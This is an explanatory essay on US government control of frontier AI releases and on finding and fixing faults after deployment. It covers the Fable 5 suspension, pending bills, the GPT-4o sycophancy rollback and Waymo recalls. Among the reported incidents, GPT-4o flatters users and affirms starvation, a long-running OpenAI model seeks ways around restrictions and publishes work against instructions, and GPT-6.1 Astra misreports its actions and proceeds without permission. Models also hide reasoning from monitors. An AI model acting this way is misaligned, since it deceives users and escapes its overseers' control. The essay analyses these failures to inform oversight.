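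The president could also give his own agencies tight deadlines. They had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. They also had 30 days to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, which could help some of the defenders that Project Glasswing left out.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence. Levi and colleagues warned that companies that stayed out might still be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or early access to federal security resources. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether developers could still share models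 with other governments. That uncertainty matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which often tests American models before release.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

At 5.21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic received an export-control directive. It ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone in order to comply, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. Willison ran a program that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the model stopped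 responding at 9.59 that evening, four hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

| Date in June and July | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | General release of Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Directive arrives; Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | Government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected organisations |
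| 30 June | Government lifts the controls after Anthropic adds safeguards |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The evidence was much harder to assess. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said the government had supplied only verbal evidence of one narrow way around the safeguards. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article in a newsletter by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to get information on how to carry out a cyberattack.

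Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found only a few minor, known flaws. It said other public models could find them too, without anyone bypassing a safeguard. If that is right, the suspension prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government did not publish its own case. Anthropic added safeguards against the technique before the government lifted the controls, so officials got a concrete change as well as a delay.

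Export controls were also poorly suited to this problem. They target foreigners, but an American criminal can use a jailbreak just as well. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and warned that companies might now need to check their users' nationality. The legal research group LawAI objects more generally to controlling frontier AI with powers that are legally doubtful, were not designed for the purpose, and give the affected company no due process. It wants legislation to replace them as soon as possible.

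Anthropic did not argue against the government having such power, but it wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In an emergency, officials may have to act before they can prove their case. A fair process could let them suspend a model immediately but require written reasons within days and a quick appeal. The 12 June letter was as fast as such a process would allow, but it came without written reasons.

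The suspension also made voluntary cooperation harder for Anthropic to refuse. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. After the suspension, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public and that investors would worry about the government being able to turn off its models at will.

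*Fable's Return and Fallout* describes a "government-mandated preview" of the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its wider release in July. Officials were therefore reviewing a model before the agencies' 1 August deadline for designing the voluntary scheme. A preview gives officials better evidence than they would have for a directive issued three days after launch, because they can test the model themselves. They can also ask for changes before customers depend on it. But without published criteria, OpenAI's customers could not know what might have stopped the release, and other developers could not prepare for the same review.

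### Congress and the bills of December 2026

Congress has been slower. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But Mythos Preview sped up the drafting. According to LawAI, the Democratic representative Lori Trahan wrote that its announcement in April had motivated her to support a bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Both were among the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, 107 days after the announcement. In early December, Trahan introduced a revised version that Obernolte had not formally joined.

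*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares this revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democratic representatives and one Republican. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
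|---|---|---|---|
| Main approach | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | A licence for each advanced model before release | Binding federal safety standards |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Tests before internal use | Not described in the comparison | Not described in the comparison | Yes |
| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow |

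Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill. It would make developers liable for harm from their models' unintended actions, and its rules on human oversight could in effect ban fully automated AI research. But most of it would not apply until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, those parts would take effect in July 2028. By then, at the recent rate, each leading developer would have released about six more flagship models. The power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately.

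Part of this delay is hard to avoid. *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reviewed OpenAI's plan for federal rules and found far more detail on overriding state laws than on how to measure risks, where to set thresholds and who would carry out assessments. Most of what the regime would need did not yet exist. A regulator that received its powers tomorrow would still have to hire staff and choose tests. Congress could shorten the wait by paying for this work now, before it agrees on the rest of a bill.

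Amodei's proposal of 30 November has five parts: compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and wider measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait would be close to the three-month interval between recent flagship models.

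Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days is much shorter. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company also delayed the first stage of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the legislative proposals met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

### China, capture and delayed benefits

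The main objection to slowing development is that China would catch up. If an American company takes six months to build each generation of models and a law adds three months to each, the company would be nine months behind schedule after three generations. Chinese open-weight models are often four to seven months behind the best American ones, so that delay could erase the lead if Chinese developers did not slow down too.

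This is close to the worst case, because the company could prepare data or work with older models during each wait. Chinese developers who train on American models' outputs would also have less to learn from. Amodei accepts the premise of the objection. He opposes a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he wants export controls and talks with China alongside any limit on pace. If the controls and talks failed, the case for long, repeated waits would become much weaker, though the case for a single 30-day review would weaken less.

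Suspending access can damage the American position too. The June directive cut off both allies and rivals, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* points out that countries that lose access to American models have a strong incentive to build their own or find less restrictive suppliers.

Another worry is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. A large developer can afford legal and audit costs that would ruin a small competitor. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to legislators in the autumn. He thought it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Six weeks later, Amodei proposed speed limits that would also bind his own company. The two episodes suggest that legislators should judge a bill by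 what its text would do, whichever company supports it.

Lighter duties for smaller developers and standards set by the government itself would reduce the danger of regulatory capture. The original FRONTIER Act had lighter duties for smaller developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate to require that the government set the standards. The coalition also wanted compulsory independent audits and no override of stricter state laws. But licensing would still let officials favour particular companies, and each approval would be worth more if they approved fewer models.

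Delay also has drawbacks for users. Waiting a month for a better model could hurt a security team that needs it to repair its software. A month matters much less for most economic benefits. For example, a company that needs two years to reorganise its work around AI loses little if the first version arrives 30 days later.

If officials are going to intervene, a delay on a known schedule before release disrupts users less than a sudden recall, because people already depend on a released product. Three days after launch, Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". After the model returned, some users found that its new safeguards blocked basic biology questions and restricted routine programming.

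### Rules that don't need a gap before release

A licence or a 30-day preview takes up time before every release. If six developers each release a flagship every 90 days and each review takes 30 days, the government has two models under review on average. If releases come twice as often, it has four, and it needs about twice as many staff or must delay the releases or review them less thoroughly. Companies would also press for a shorter review, since 30 days would be two-thirds of the 45 days between each company's releases.

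Other rules apply continuously, so they do not depend on this interval. California requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York requires reports within 72 hours. These deadlines run from the incident or its discovery, regardless of the model's age. More releases may produce more incidents to report, but these rules do not require companies to delay a product while they wait for an official response.

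Inspectors who work inside a company can also follow several models at once. The SAFE AI Act would combine this with required testing before deployment. If a company released a model every six weeks, its inspectors would still know its systems and staff, but they would have less time to study each model.

The White House's voluntary accord with six AI companies has a similar form. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported in September that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no dates at first, but each company must now have a team to monitor model safety, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and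 the companies aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then. None of these dates depends on a model's release, but the accord is still voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could hire an auditor on time and release several models before the first audit was complete.

Standing duties are also weaker in one important way, because an incident report comes after something has gone wrong, which may be too late if the first incident is a catastrophe. For models that might cause one, there is still good reason to require tests and approval before the models are used, including internally if the danger begins there.

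The power to suspend a model can limit the damage when earlier checks fail. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill of 23 July that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Fable 5 case suggests that a developer can obey such an order within hours if the model runs on computers the developer controls. A developer cannot shut down copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded, so any required approval has to come before the weights are published.

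## Finding and fixing problems after release

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep changing it after release. There are six main ways to limit the damage from a fault at that stage, and each depends on something that may be missing.

| Tool | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual rollout to a growing share of users | A good measure of harm among the first users, and time to wait | Faults too rare or too slow to show up among the first users |
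| Usage monitoring | Access to conversations, and people to review suspicious ones | Models running on other people's computers, and misuse that looks like ordinary work |
| Incident reports | People who recognise a fault and report it | Faults that users like or don't notice |
| Updated safeguards | Examples of the fault to train and test against | New ways around the safeguards |
| Return to an older version | An older version that still works | Faults that both versions share |
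| Withdrawal | Control of the computers, and willingness to lose income | Downloaded copies, and customers who can't work without the model |

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg report that when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about going hungry, ChatGPT provided them.

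By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI needed about three days to recognise the fault and five to withdraw the update completely. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company did not publish how many of them used the faulty version, so 500 million is a rough upper limit.

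The fault came from several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI trains its models partly with *reward signals*, scores that make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also liked the new version. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results and released it.

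OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users before launch, and the trial made matters worse by giving the company a reason to release it. A longer trial of the same kind would probably not have helped, because it would still have measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattering ones.

OpenAI promised afterwards to let faults such as deception block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely. It seems to have kept this promise at least once. In September 2026 it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about which actions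 it had taken and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission.

### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains the company's policy of *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a series of gradually stronger models. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap, and thought it should prepare by treating each existing system more cautiously than its abilities seemed to require, as it did with GPT-2. It now expects steady progress, and argues that in this case "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because developers learn from the use of each system how to make the next one safe, and society has time to adapt.

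Finding and fixing problems after release works only as long as the next system resembles the current one. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are not definitive for future models. It also expects that some models may be too risky for general release, in which case it might test them in secure settings, restrict them to trusted users, or release only tools they have developed.

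Critics object that the public bears the risk of the trial. ChatGPT's users did not agree to test a more flattering model in April 2025, and OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The risk also extends to companies that criminals attack with a model's help. Unlike users, these companies can't opt out and don't get a free or cheap service in return.

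Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, made a related complaint that the company's essay pushed it towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The decision on GPT-4o a few weeks later fits his description fairly well. OpenAI went ahead with the launch because the testers who felt uneasy had no proof.

Developers can get part of the benefit without involving the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a limited number of staff used, under supervision, a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI's tests had not caught this, so the company suspended access. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions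 over long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, since a series of steps can be harmful even if each step looks acceptable.

OpenAI then replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and staff judged every action the safeguards missed to be minor. The company restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

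This is good evidence for OpenAI's claim that real use reveals what tests miss, but weaker evidence for releasing a model to hundreds of millions of people, because a small group was enough to find these faults. A company's staff are not typical users, though. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, a use the company had not made a primary focus. Programmers testing a coding agent at work would be unlikely to discover that.

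In 2025, OpenAI also promised opt-in trials with outside volunteers for some updates. Such trials would be fairer than unannounced ones, but volunteers are probably more experienced and confident than the people most likely to be harmed, so a developer would still need to watch the wider release closely.

### How harm adds up

The expected number of people or tasks that a fault harms is roughly

H = p × u × (d + r)

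where *p* is the share of uses that go wrong, *u* is the number of uses per day, *d* is the number of days until the developer detects the fault, and *r* is the number of days it then takes to repair it. If one use in a million goes wrong, people use the product 50 million times a day, detection takes three days and repair takes two, the fault causes 50 failures a day for five days, or 250 in total.

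Detection often depends on how many cases have occurred. If a developer recognises a fault after *k* cases, then d = k/(p × u), and the formula becomes

H = k + p × u × r

A gradual rollout reduces *u*, and with it the harm done while engineers work on the repair. It does not change *k*, the number of cases the developer has to see before it realises there is a problem.

Suppose people use a product 200 million times a day and the company has an update ready. It can release the update to everyone at once, or limit it to 1 per cent of uses for a week and then release it to everyone if it has found no fault. In either case, the company recognises a fault after 20 visible cases and needs one more day to withdraw the update.

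| Invented fault | Cases with a full launch | Cases with a week at 1% first |
|---|---|---|
| One use in 100,000, visible at once | 2,020 | 40 |
| One use in 100 million, visible at once | 22 | 22 |
| One use in 100,000, visible after 30 days | About 62,000 | About 50,000 |

For the common, visible fault, the rollout prevents 98 per cent of the harm, because only 20 more cases, instead of 2,000, occur during the day it takes to withdraw the update.

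The company will probably miss the very rare fault during the trial. People use the update 14 million times that week, so the company can expect only 0.14 cases. If it sees none, it can conclude only that the fault affects fewer than about one use in 4.7 million, by the 3/n rule for clean tests. The company would have to wait about 1,000 days at the 1 per cent stage to see 20 cases.

If a fault this rare helps someone to start an epidemic, the developer can't use the first case as its warning.

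With the delayed fault, the trial ends and the company launches the update to everyone on day 7, but the first cases from the trial only become visible on day 30. The company withdraws the update on day 32. If it had limited the update to 1 per cent of users until then, there would have been only 640 cases. A trial therefore has to last longer than the harm takes to appear. A company could wait a month for each update, but it could hardly wait the years it may take for doctors to lose a skill or for teenagers to become dependent on a chatbot.

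### Why detection takes time

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, became worse in three ways in spring 2026. Anthropic published the dates.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waiting times | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| A fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

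Users quickly complained that the tool felt less intelligent, according to The Decoder. Anthropic began to investigate in early March, but at first it could not tell the reports from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its own staff's use initially reproduced the problems. The changes reached different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Gradual rollouts limit the number of people exposed to each change, but running several at once makes it harder to tell which change caused a problem.

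The instruction to write shorter answers had passed weeks of internal testing. InfoQ (2026) reported that broader tests during the investigation found that it reduced quality by 3 per cent. A drop of that size takes many trials to detect. If a model's success rate falls from 80 to 77 per cent, testers need about 2,900 tasks for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

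These faults affected quality rather than safety, and the paying programmers who encountered them had good reason to complain. Even so, one fault lasted almost five weeks. A fault that harms people without annoying them could last much longer unless the developer looks for it.

Developers can automate some of this searching. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic asks Claude, after each response, whether the conversation is potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Since June, it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

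A false-positive rate of 1 per cent still means many false alarms. If there are 100 million conversations a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, the system would flag about 7,800 of the 10,000 harmful conversations, along with a million harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. Reviewers could not read them all, which is why the urgency rating matters. The 78 per cent also compares one AI judgement with another, so it leaves out any misuse that both missed. And because the model assesses its own conversation, a user who has tricked it into helping may also have tricked it into rating the conversation harmless.

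Anthropic told the Associated Press (2026) that it had blocked all the malicious activity it identified, strengthened its safeguards as a result, and shared information with governments and other companies. This covers only the misuse it found. New ways around the safeguards keep appearing, and Anthropic also searches for them itself. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a comparison between an automated attacker and the outsiders Anthropic had paid to break its biological-weapons filters between April and September. In October, Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of having the automated attacker match or exceed their combined findings. Such a system can run after every update, but engineers still have to fix the problems it finds.

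Monitors that read what a model writes can also miss important reasoning, because the model may not write it down. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had also found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

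Lindsey's team at Anthropic works on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. Some of its tools translate a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it runs, into readable text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in production, but Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Monitors of activations can still be useful as a second check. Suppose a monitor of written reasoning misses 20 per cent of bad actions and a monitor of activations misses half. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 10 per cent of bad actions will get past both. But if the second monitor misses everything that the first one does, adding it achieves nothing. Developers therefore need to know which cases each monitor misses, as well as how many.

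Public incident reports let other developers look for the same fault in their own models. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. A month after Anthropic disclosed break-ins during testing, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed changes including better containment and monitoring and new practices for outside evaluators. Such reports are most useful when they explain the cause and the fix as well as what happened, but they depend on the developer noticing the incident.

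### Waymo's record and its recalls

Waymo has expanded its driverless taxi service over several years, adding cities and types of road much more slowly than OpenAI updates ChatGPT. By June 2026 it had data from more than 270 million driverless miles. In Waymo's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

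Few AI developers could make a similar comparison, because they have neither an agreed count of harms nor a human record to compare it with. Waymo's cars have driven far enough to compare injuries, but not to compare deaths reliably. Americans die in road accidents at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 270 million miles.

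A good average can also hide particular faults. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that some had driven past ramp-closure signs into those zones. A recall here is a formal notice of a safety defect, which the company usually fixes with a software update. Waymo updated the software, but its cars entered construction zones again. In November, California barred them from its freeways and Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide.

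Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for driving in closed freeway lanes. Waymo had not yet found a remedy for this, and nobody had been hurt in those incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had completed that repair two weeks before it filed the recall.

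The same article describes a federal inquiry into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed a software fix. In the formula above, *r* must therefore extend until the repair works, which may be long after the company releases it. A developer can tell whether the repair works only by monitoring for the same fault after the update.

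Waymo's slow expansion limited the number of cars with these faults, though it did not prevent them. The company could also stop using freeways while still carrying passengers on city streets. AI developers can sometimes block a single ability in the same way, as Anthropic did with most biology questions in Fable 5.

### Harms that a repair can't undo

OpenAI could restore an older version of GPT-4o in a day, and Anthropic disabled Fable 5 within hours of the government's order. But neither company could undo what had already happened, such as a user leaving a job or a marriage because a flattering chatbot approved.

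How much this matters depends on whether the harm can be reversed. A programmer can run Claude Code again after a bad week in March, and a company can correct a wrong invoice. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. Reviewing a model's work afterwards may be enough for a reversible harm, but a safeguard against an irreversible one has to work before the model acts.

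Downloaded weights are the clearest example of a release that can't be reversed. The developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the faulty one can keep it, so for them *r* never ends.

A fix made after release cannot take back dangerous information that a model has already given out. If a model explains to someone how to make a pathogen more infectious, a filter added the next morning will stop other people from getting the same answer, but the first person still has it. The developer can close the account and alert the authorities, who may be able to act before that person uses the information.

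Agents can cause irreversible harm without anyone intending it. OpenAI's long-running model posted its programming contest solution on a public website, despite instructions to share it only inside the company. Staff quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it. OpenAI lists six later record entries that cite it, one of them submitted by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The post did no damage because it contained only a better way to train a small model. If it had contained customers' medical records, closing it would have been too late to keep them private.

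Deliberate attacks also leave damage that banning the attacker can't repair. In 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues, suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations. Anthropic disrupted the campaign, but closing an attacker's account can't retrieve data that has already been copied.

Users can make some of an agent's actions reversible by adding a delay. A bank can hold an agent's payments for an hour, and a programmer can let an agent change a copy of a database instead of the original. For actions that nobody can delay or reverse, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, the agent has to ask first. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes failed to ask, so OpenAI had good reason to stop it before release.
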